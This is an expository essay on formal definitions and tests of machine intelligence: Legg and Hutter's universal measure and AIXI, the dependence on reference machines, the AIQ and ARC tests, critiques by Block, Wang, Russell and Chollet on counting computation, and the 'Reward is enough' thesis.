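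For example, suppose an agent sees three bits and has to guess the fourth, and all sixteen four-bit sequences are equally likely. After 111, the next bit is 1 in one sequence and 0 in another, so either guess is right half the time. The same is true after any other three bits, so every rule for guessing, clever or foolish, has an average score of exactly one half.

Hibbard proved a version of this for agents that act. The environments are machines with a finite number of states that never return to a state they have left, and all machines of the same size have equal weight. For any machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0 for that action in that state. The agent has never been in that state before, so it cannot tell from its history which of the two machines it is in. Across the whole set, every agent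 therefore gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give all environments equal weight. On any ordinary reference machine, the sequence 1111 has a shorter program than 1110 and so has more weight, which means an agent that guesses 1 after 111 will do better than one that guesses 0. Hernández-Orallo adds that the theorem's conditions are implausible for real-world problems. Physical laws and living things generate these problems, so a problem and its exact opposite are unlikely to be equally probable. Hibbard similarly concludes from the proof about agents that a useful measure must weight environments so that an agent can predict the future from the past.

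This reply is sound, but it means that every difference between agents' scores depends on the weights. All agents would get the same score if the environments were weighted equally, so the ranking depends on which environments get the most weight, and the reference machine determines that.

### Whose computer?

Switching to another reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but a constant of ten bits can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine can alter the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple, and said that nobody had yet found an elegant way to choose a standard machine.

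Hibbard proved that the effect can be as large as one likes. For any environment, there is a universal machine that gives it half the possible weight. For example, Hibbard's construction would produce a machine that runs chess when its program is the single digit 1, and runs any other environment only when the program starts with, say, eleven zeros. This machine can still compute everything an ordinary machine can, but all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048. If Deep Blue's value at chess is 0.9 and the basic learner's is 0.1, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45 on this machine and the basic learner about 0.05.

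In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself extended this criticism to AIXI and described their results as "entirely negative". Suppose AIXI, built on an ordinary reference machine, would begin by pressing a left-hand button. Consider an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that begins this way and always gives the maximum reward to any other agent. A second reference machine can give this environment 99 per cent of the weight. An examiner who measures intelligence with the second machine would give AIXI a score of at most 0.01, and would give any agent that begins by pressing something else at least 0.99.

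One can also keep the measure fixed and give AIXI a bad prior. Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button, and construct an environment that enforces it. As long as the agent obeys, the environment behaves as an ordinary AIXI would expect the world to behave. If the agent disobeys, its reward drops to zero and stays there. Suppose AIXI's prior favours this environment by 100 to 1. Disobeying then has an expected value of less than 0.01, so AIXI will obey as long as it expects obedience to earn more than that. Obeying never gives AIXI evidence against the threat, because its observations would be the same with or without the threat until it disobeyed.

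Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, AIXI can do worse than chance even at sequence prediction. If the enforced policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will earn a third of the available reward, whereas random guessing would earn half. Also, for any computable policy and any margin, there is a reference machine on which the policy's intelligence score is within that margin of the maximum. This holds even for a policy of doing nothing.

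For an agent with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which all policies score exactly the same. Each program on this machine begins with a key that scrambles the agent's actions, and every key has equal weight, so whatever the agent does is equivalent to pressing randomly relabelled buttons. With this machine, the universal prior reproduces the No Free Lunch result it was supposed to avoid.

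The choice of machine matters much less for Solomonoff's predictor. A bad machine may cause it to make more mistakes, but it keeps receiving evidence and eventually recovers. An agent with a bad prior may overestimate the danger of exploring and never gather the evidence that would correct the prior, or underestimate the danger and take a single action from which it can't recover.

Defenders can fairly say that nobody would choose these machines except to make trouble, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried treating machines as more natural if other machines can simulate them with short programs, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from some standard machine. Someone would then have to choose the standard,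 and short translations still wouldn't exclude every bad machine. One of the dogmatic machines needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs when the threshold for disobedience is 0.01. The translation in the other direction gets longer as the enforced policy becomes more complex, so it can also be short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) suggested a different defence, that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score well on any reference machine if it could first practise on sample environments. Practice would teach AIXI not to begin with the fatal button. It might not help an agent with a dogmatic prior, which would be just as unwilling to experiment during practice.

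### A distinction that every policy shares

Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal gave theorists another reason to think it was special. Pareto optimality means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee seems to avoid any choice of weights, because it compares policies one environment at a time.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments. Any rival that might beat a policy must choose a different action from it at some point in some history. There is a computable environment that leads both policies to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever after the first policy's action and nothing after the rival's. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy" environment. AIXI's Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish it from a program that prints the digits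 of $\sqrt{e}$.

Some other agents have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the reference machine. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, for example, adds extra exploration to AIXI's planning. In every computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero over time. But an agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where the best value still available is very low and easy to achieve. BayesExp also has to explore by taking actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. Leike and Hutter therefore leave open what a good standard of optimality would be, and conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

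These results undermine the claim that the formula provides a single, objective scale, although for any fixed reference machine the scores are still well defined and AIXI has the highest. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much rankings vary among reasonable choices of reference machine, which experiments would need to test.

### Ten thousand random programs

Legg and Veness converted the formula into a test that a computer can run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated environments by choosing the symbols of a program at random, instead of calculating the complexity of each environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sampling itself gives simpler environments more weight.

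Legg and Veness's reference machine was a version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, so that some environments would involve chance. In each cycle the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness threw out programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, because some of them might never finish. They also ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore averages zero, and an environment that always gives the same reward adds nothing to an agent's average.

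They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs each. One acted at random. Another, Freq, usually chose the action with the highest average reward so far and ignored its observations. Three used forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to in each situation. The most elaborate, MC-AIXI, is a computable approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by sampling possible futures.

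In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. From worst to best, they were random action, Freq, the three Q-learners from simplest to most refined, and MC-AIXI. In shorter trials the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI did relatively worse because its more complex model took longer to learn. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it had more time to plan. Allowing it to learn a larger model also helped at first, but the benefit seemed to level off.

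Legg and Veness then altered the reference machine. They gave it 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, allowed longer observations, swapped the positions of observation and reward, and permitted more computation. The ranking stayed much the same. This is encouraging, and more relevant to practice than the machines that Hibbard, and separately Leike and Hutter, devised to cause problems for the measure. But Legg and Veness made only small changes to a single machine, and they described dependence on the machine as perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. All six agents were also simple programs that people could rank in advance. The test would be more useful if it could settle disagreements about how agents should be ranked.

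A very different reference machine might not give the same results. Legg and Veness note that if the machine resembled Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments that involve lists would have short programs and therefore more weight. A machine based on Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. For agents that have to cope with the real world, Legg and Veness suggest that a complex machine should resemble that world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and some elementary physics built in. Hibbard similarly proposes that environment programs should use ordinary arithmetic, because physics does.

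If we choose the reference machine this way, the measure reflects how well an agent would do in worlds somewhat like ours. That's worth knowing, but this choice gives up part of what Legg and Hutter hoped to gain by basing the measure on computation, which was to avoid defining intelligence from the viewpoint of any particular culture or species. The choice of machine also becomes a claim about the world, and someone who thinks social situations matter more than physical ones will want a different machine.

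### Environments that separate nobody

Even with a sensible reference machine, a random sample contains many environments that are no use for comparing agents, because almost any two agents will do equally well in them. In the ANYNT project, which tried to turn formal definitions of intelligence into practical tests, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues give several examples. Some environments stop interacting. Others always give the same observation and reward, and these are highly probable on many reference machines because their programs are so short. Others give random rewards.

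Such environments don't change the ranking in the formula, as the 3-bit example showed, but they leave less weight for the environments that distinguish good agents from bad ones. They also take up time in a test. If one of them has a complexity of one bit, it will make up half of the sample, and an examiner who samples a hundred environments may learn very little from most of them. A complex environment can also fail to test anything if its difficult patterns lie in places that the agent never reaches.

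Insa-Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping only environments in which the agent can always influence its rewards. Rewards should range from −1 to 1, and a random agent should average zero. These restrictions make a test more efficient, but they also rule out death, because an agent can never reach a point after which its actions make no difference. On such a test, a robot that is careful near cliffs has no advantage over one whose recklessness would soon destroy it in the real world.

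### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) used an earlier version of this test to compare people with Q-learning. Each environment had three to nine cells, with randomly generated connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells, each repeating a fixed pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see everything but had to work out which character was which and where each would go next.

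Twenty PhD students and staff from a university department each played seven environments, for a total of 350 moves. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with no skull or similar image to identify Evil. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259 in the same environments, on a scale where random moves average zero. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the number of cells had no significant effect either. Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, and this effect was stronger for Q-learning.

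Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested only twenty people, so their experiment can't rule out a small difference between people and Q-learning in either direction. But it is evidence against the large human lead you would expect on a test of general intelligence. Q-learning is a simple method that can't hold a conversation, and the researchers don't consider it very intelligent. They concluded that their test wasn't general enough.

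Some features of the experiment favoured Q-learning. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings and kept one that did well in environments of this kind. They had also simplified the environments by making Good and Evil ignore the player and repeat their patterns. Legg and Veness suspect that this random structure suits algorithms better than people, who are good at meaningful patterns. Longer trials might not have helped the people much, though, since they found some of the most complex patterns very difficult and Q-learning improves with practice.

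This result resembles an earlier one, though the cause was the opposite. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as a person on ordinary IQ tests. IQ tests rely on the assumption that anyone who can do the puzzles can do a lot else, which is true of people but not of those programs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used environments chosen without assumptions about the test-taker, and their test missed most of what people can do.

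A defender of universal intelligence could accept the result. Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether people would score much better than machine learning programs, and perhaps in abstract environments they don't. But this makes it harder to use the formula to define what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. When Deep Blue scored below a simple learner, the result counted in the formula's favour because it matched what people already thought. By the same reasoning, if a person scores about the same as Q-learning, that should count against the formula, or at least against the simplified version these researchers tested.

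### One scale or many?

Some researchers think no improvement to the test would help, because there is no single quantity for it to measure. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish two views. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and surroundings, and that ranking them on one scale is meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues classify Legg and Hutter's formula as realist because it assumes that results from different environments can be compared and added up.

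The pluralists' examples include desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far they have walked and in what direction. This would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that navigates by landmarks would do much better. Suppose the ant's value is 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, and the other animal's values are 0.2 and 0.8. If the desert has weight 1/4 and the forest 1/16, the ant scores 0.23 and the other animal 0.10. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking, with the ant scoring 0.08 and the other animal 0.21.

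A realist can reply that the ant and the other animal are solving the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and that each has an approximate solution suited to its surroundings. Pluralists answer that "route planning" is a category human observers impose. In their view, the animals have different problems because they are different agents in different places, so there is no common task at which one could be better.

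One can agree with the pluralists about the ranking without accepting this last step. Comparing prices between two cities presents a similar difficulty. If everything costs more in one city, that city is more expensive whatever people buy. If rent is higher in one and food in the other, the answer depends on how much of each people buy. Leike and Hutter's theorem about Pareto optimality means that comparing agents over all computable environments is always like the second case. No agent does better than another in one environment without doing worse in some other, so every ranking depends on the weights. But economists still make useful price comparisons by looking at what people actually buy. Similarly, two household robots face much the same environments, so a weighted average of their results can be informative. An ant and a theorem prover have almost no environments in common, and it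 is hard to see what anyone would learn from ranking them.

Oldenburg and colleagues allow for positions in between. Someone can believe that intelligence is a single thing and still test abilities one at a time, because nobody has a good universal test. Many AI benchmarks combine the two approaches by scoring systems on law, mathematics and other subjects, then averaging the scores. The theory's founders remain closer to the realist end. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still described machine intelligence as a continuum with universal AI as its endpoint.

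Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If we judge every creature only by how well it copes with its own surroundings, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The triviality objection therefore applies to the framework's critics too. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists might do better to ask narrower questions, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficiently it uses what it has.

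## Must a theory of intelligence count the cost of thinking?

In the agent-environment framework, the environment waits for each action, however long the agent takes to choose it. Suppose two chess programs always pick the same moves, but one needs a second per move and the other needs a century. A policy doesn't include the work of finding the moves, so the two programs have the same policy, and therefore the same value in every environment and the same universal intelligence.

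AIXI can top Legg and Hutter's scale only because the scale ignores how much computation an agent uses, since AIXI considers every computable environment before each move. Some researchers think that intelligence consists largely in making good use of limited resources, so a theory that ignores computation leaves out what it is supposed to explain. Others think that computation matters to people who build and test intelligent systems but does not belong in the definition of intelligence.

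### The intelligence of a toaster

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gives the best-known example of good behaviour without thought, a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Programmers first write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. Each time the examiner types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything said so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

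The list is finite but enormous. If a conversation has twenty remarks and each carries 100 bits of information, the number of possible conversations is

$$2^{20 \times 100} = 2^{2000} \approx 10^{602}$$

Block's own rough estimate, for a hundred sentences of twenty words, is $10^{1500}$. The programmers can save space by storing a single reply to each thing the examiner might say, so that only the examiner's remarks vary. With ten remarks on each side, that still leaves $2^{1000}$ cases, or about $10^{301}$, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms.

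Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. Block therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system that produces it.

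In the framework's terms, Block's list is a policy written out in full. Legg and Hutter accept that one could use his argument against their measure, as against any test that looks only at behaviour. They reply that a machine with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that they "simply do not care" whether it does so with a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. Block had already considered some apparent faults in the machine's conversation and argued that people have similar limits. It can't discuss this morning's news, but neither could Robinson Crusoe. It runs out of replies when the hour is up, but death also limits how long a person can talk.

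Block also denies that the size of the table matters, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. But size matters a great deal to what we can infer from a conversation about an actual machine. No real machine can store $10^{301}$ replies, so one that talks sensibly for an hour, whatever the examiner says, must work out its replies from something far smaller. Limits on memory therefore make behaviour much better evidence of what is happening inside the machine. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's proposal that the Turing test also require the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject.

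Block anticipated a similar amendment, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in computation. He says anyone who adopts it concedes his main point, because it is a condition on internal processes. He also thinks it is hard to formulate. A trimmed-down version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, but people might not qualify if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

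Block's other example is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and types whatever you would type. The computation it needs doesn't have to grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer, but he doesn't think it is intelligent either. This verdict is much less obvious than the one on the table, since the simulation would include everything your brain does. The example also shows that Block objects to the kind of process rather than the amount of computation, and one that takes very little could still be the wrong kind.

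### Too little knowledge and too little time

Pei Wang, who designs general-purpose reasoning systems, made scarcity part of his definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote his 1995 version, which defines intelligence as a system's ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang uses "insufficient" to mean that the system has a fixed amount of processing power, that new tasks can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines, and that the tasks can be about anything.

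A doctor in a crowded emergency department works under these conditions. While she examines a man with chest pain, two more patients arrive. She can't go through every case she has seen, so she has to choose what to think about, stop when her answer is good enough, and change her mind if the next test surprises her. For Wang, this is intelligent because she is handling the shortage, while a program that sorts a list by a fixed method, with all the time and memory it needs, is only computing.

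AIXI starts with little knowledge of its environment, but Wang criticises it for having unlimited resources. In his view, intelligence exists to cope with limited resources, so removing the limits removes the problem it solves. For example, an agent that can examine every hypothesis doesn't need a method for choosing which ones to spend time on. Wang therefore rejects the kind of defence that compares AIXI to the frictionless plane in a physics textbook, an idealisation that real planes approach as they get smoother.

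Wang developed the case in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares rival definitions against a set of criteria. *On the universal definition of intelligence* explains that he adapted these criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's paper in 2020, along with his response. The commentators, who included Legg, Sutton and François Chollet, did not settle on his definition. Sutton argued for one by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". McCarthy's definition doesn't mention scarcity. Peter Stone, another AI researcher, asked for a broader and more inclusive definition of AI.

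Wang's definition runs into a difficulty when the shortage of computing resources ends. Suppose a program answers medical questions on an old laptop by choosing carefully which records to consult, and somebody then moves it to a computer so fast that it can consult them all. Its answers improve, but if we read the definition literally, it is no longer intelligent. Legg and Hutter made a similar objection in 2007, writing that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

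Wang's defenders can answer that the definition concerns how a system is designed to work, not how hard its current task is. The medical program would still be able to choose among records if it had a billion of them. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that to test whether a system is intelligent, we would give it less knowledge or fewer resources than it needs and see how well it performs.

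### The best program for the machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a different approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They kept the usual standard of success, which is expected utility, and changed what competes for it. In their account the world keeps moving while the agent computes, and the candidates are programs that a particular machine can run. The bounded-optimal program is

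$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(\text{Agent}(l, M), \mathbf{E}, U)$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on it, and $\text{Agent}(l, M)$ is the behaviour, including delays, that results when $M$ runs program $l$. $\mathbf{E}$ is the class of environments and $U$ is the utility function. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so there is always at least one best program.

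Russell and Subramanian use the example of a machine that sorts mail. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the conveyor belt carries each letter past the last bin after three seconds, and the designer has three programs for reading addresses:

| Program | Time per letter | Correct if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | 80% |
| B | 2 seconds | 92% |
| C | 5 seconds | 99% |

C is best in the original framework because the letters would wait for it, but on the real belt it never sorts a letter, so B is best. If the post office buys a computer twice as fast, C will take 2.5 seconds and be best on the belt too.

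Designers often don't know the deadline, and one of Russell and Subramanian's results covers this case. The machine runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then the best for four, and so on, always keeping the latest finished answer. If the belt moves on just before the seventh second, the machine has finished only the one-second and two-second programs, and the time spent on the four-second program is wasted. But a machine four times as fast would by then have finished the eight-second program, whose answer is at least as good as any the original machine could have produced in seven seconds. The same factor of four is enough for any deadline, so on the faster machine this schedule does as well as a program designed for the original machine with full knowledge of how likely each deadline is.

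The definition also prevents a regress. An agent that reasons about how long to reason uses time on that too, and could then reason about whether that was worthwhile, and so on. Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by comparing whole programs from outside, including whatever rules each one uses to decide when to stop. But someone still has to find the best program, which could take far more computation than running it, and the definition doesn't count that search.

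Bounded optimality also does not measure how intelligent a program is. If $\mathbf{E}$ contains only one house and one heater, the best program may be a thermostat's. To measure general intelligence, we would have to choose a wide class of environments and weight them, which brings back the dispute over weights.

### What a learner had to be given

François Chollet, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill at any task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. His formula can be put in words:

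- Choose a range of tasks and, for each task, a level of skill that counts as success.
- For each course of training that gets the system to that level, estimate the generalisation difficulty. This is the share of a good solution that goes beyond what the training situations alone would teach.
- Divide this by the sum of the system's priors (what it already knew about the task) and its experience (what it learned about the task from the training).
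- Average the results over the possible courses of training, giving likelier ones more weight, and then over the tasks, giving more weight to valuable ones.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game to the same standard, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both begin with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while the other needs 0.5 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. If the practice hands had covered everything that could come up, the difficulty would have been zero and both programs would have scored zero.

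Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute his formula exactly, and it depends on a reference machine just as Legg and Hutter's does. Unlike them, he chooses tasks that people can do, because he considers human abilities the practical standard for general intelligence. His main formula penalizes a learner only for its priors and experience, though he lists computation, time, energy and risk as further kinds of efficiency that one could include.

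### What the ARC tests charge for

Chollet's ARC tests put the idea into practice. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The puzzles are new, so memorised answers don't help, and they rely only on simple notions such as objects and counting, so everyone starts with similar priors. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal.

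The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 charges for experience. On each level, as The Decoder reported, the score is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A program that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 per cent on that level, and one that needs fewer actions than a person scores no more than 100 per cent. For the human figure, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed the level.

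The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That result used software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The foundation published what it spent at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

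| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In both set-ups, the model cost the least to run when it reasoned the most per move, presumably because better plans need fewer turns. It was still expensive compared with people. The foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 it spent on the model's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

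By November the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model achieved this with its reasoning preserved, and that it scored 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent. The test therefore no longer separates the best models from people by how much experience they need, provided the models can keep their own reasoning. Its scoring never counted the vast amount of text the models had learned from beforehand. That text helps less because the games are new, but Chollet's formula would count any such help as part of the priors.

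The ARC Prize foundation accounts for computation separately from the score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and says that "true intelligence" means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". The issue became pressing in December 2024, when the foundation tested OpenAI's o3 model at two levels of computation, one 172 times the other. According to its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the Grand Prize remained reserved for an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85 per cent.

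The competition fixes the hardware and the running time, so the task is close to finding a bounded-optimal program. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, and that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Much of the work went into fitting a language model with 176 billion parameters onto the permitted hardware, for example by removing parts of the network and storing many of its weights in three bits each. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

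### Efficiency as engineering

Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence shouldn't include a limit on computing resources, because such a limit is "either superfluous, or wrong". If resource limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them and the definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, the definition would exclude machines that had escaped them. Legg and Hutter also ask us to imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They consider getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but they treat this efficiency as the ratio of intelligence to computation, not as intelligence itself. They also point out that an agent that learns quickly from little data already scores higher on their measure,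 since an agent that learns slowly collects less reward.

The figures on cost give some support to leaving it out of a theory of intelligence, because it isn't clear what to count. The ARC Prize Foundation's figure of $12.78 per game is mostly payment for a person's time. The foundation estimates that the electricity to power the person's brain would cost only 0.067 cents per game, about 19,000 times less. Prices for AI are also an uncertain measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. That matters to customers, but OpenAI also made its new flagship 20 per cent cheaper per token than the old one, and charging less for a model doesn't make it more intelligent.

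Time is different from money and brain size. If two students get every question right, one in ten minutes and the other in ten hours, most people will think the faster one is more intelligent, or at least has more of something that belongs to intelligence. The rat example doesn't address speed, because the rat is supposed to be as quick as the person. "Superfluous" is true only if the agents being compared are subject to the limits, and AIXI, which is at the top of the scale, is not.

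The proposals also disagree about Block's machine:

| Proposal | What it counts | Verdict on the conversation table |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Results only | As intelligent as anything that would give the same replies |
| Wang's definition | Adapting under a shortage of knowledge, time and memory | Not intelligent, because it never adapts |
| Bounded optimality | Results of a program on a given machine | No real machine could run it |
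| Chollet's measure | Learning from few priors and little experience | A low score, because the programmers supplied the whole skill |

If someone found a way to store the table, bounded optimality would no longer rule the machine out, but Wang's definition and Chollet's measure would still count against it. A person who shares Block's intuition about the toaster should therefore judge a system by how it learns rather than by the resources it needs to run.

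### Putting a clock in the framework

One established way to count computation is to change the measure of complexity. In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed adding a charge for running time to the length of a program:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $t(p)$ is the number of steps the program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time adds as much to the score as one extra bit of length. A 100-bit program that runs for $2^{60}$ steps scores 160, which is worse than the 150 scored by a 130-bit program that runs for $2^{20}$ steps.

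Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable. If a program that spells out $x$ has a $Kt$ score of 200, any better program must be shorter than 200 bits and finish in fewer than $2^{200}$ steps. A search can stop each candidate at its time limit, so it never gets stuck on a program that runs forever. The C-Test uses $Kt$ to grade its questions. To turn universal intelligence into a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest using either $Kt$ or Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which also penalises slow programs.

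But in that role $Kt$ counts only the environment's computation, not the agent's. Hutter did limit the agent's computation in a version of AIXI called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per action. He proved that it does at least as well as any such program that provably doesn't overestimate its own performance. However, AIXI*tl* itself needs roughly $t \times 2^l$ steps per action. With programs of just 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ times the limit $t$, and the theorem assumes that the environment pauses until the agent acts.

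A theory can account for the time an agent spends thinking by letting the environment run on a clock. At each tick the environment moves on, whether or not the agent has finished thinking, and treats the absence of an answer as an action, like silence in a conversation. The agent is now a program together with the machine that runs it. Its policy is whatever the pair does, including any delays, and its value is still the expected total reward, so the score needs no separate penalty for computation. For example, a robot that takes a minute to decide to step out of the way of a car has the policy of standing still for that minute, and it loses reward if the car hits it. Other resources can be included in the same way, for example if the robot's battery runs down as it thinks.

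This version still covers every task that the original did, because an environment can stay unchanged until an action arrives. It can also represent the difference between chess with a clock and chess without one, which the original cannot. However, the theory no longer has one best agent for all machines. AIXI loses that position because it can't run on any machine, and no other agent takes its place. The best program may be a set of reflexes on a slow computer and a planner on a fast one. Rankings therefore depend on the agent's own machine as well as on the reference machine that sets the weights. This added dependence is easier to accept, because nobody has to choose the agent's machine on philosophical grounds. It is physical hardware that an examiner can specify along with a time limit, such as four graphics processors for twelve hours.

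## What has the framework let people prove or predict?

The agent-environment framework can describe almost any behaviour, which is why some critics call it empty. A framework this general can still be informative if it leads to results that could have come out otherwise. Arithmetic, for example, applies to anything we can count, and people use it to prove things that nobody would have guessed.

### Squirrels, kitchens and pebbles

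The boldest claim made in the framework's terms is that perception, memory, language and social skill all serve to maximise reward, and that a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce them all (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, *Reward is enough*, 2021). Researchers usually study these abilities as separate problems, each with its own measure of success.

A squirrel, for example, may only need to keep its hunger down, but to do that it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. It doesn't need a separate reward for remembering. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell dirty plates from clean ones and persuade children to make less mess.

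Silver and colleagues conclude that intelligence may emerge under many different rewards, including ones that aren't sensible. They imagine an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example. The program learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward during the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned to handle all of them together and discovered new openings. When its designers applied the same method to chess, it learned ideas specific to chess, such as the value of mobile pieces.

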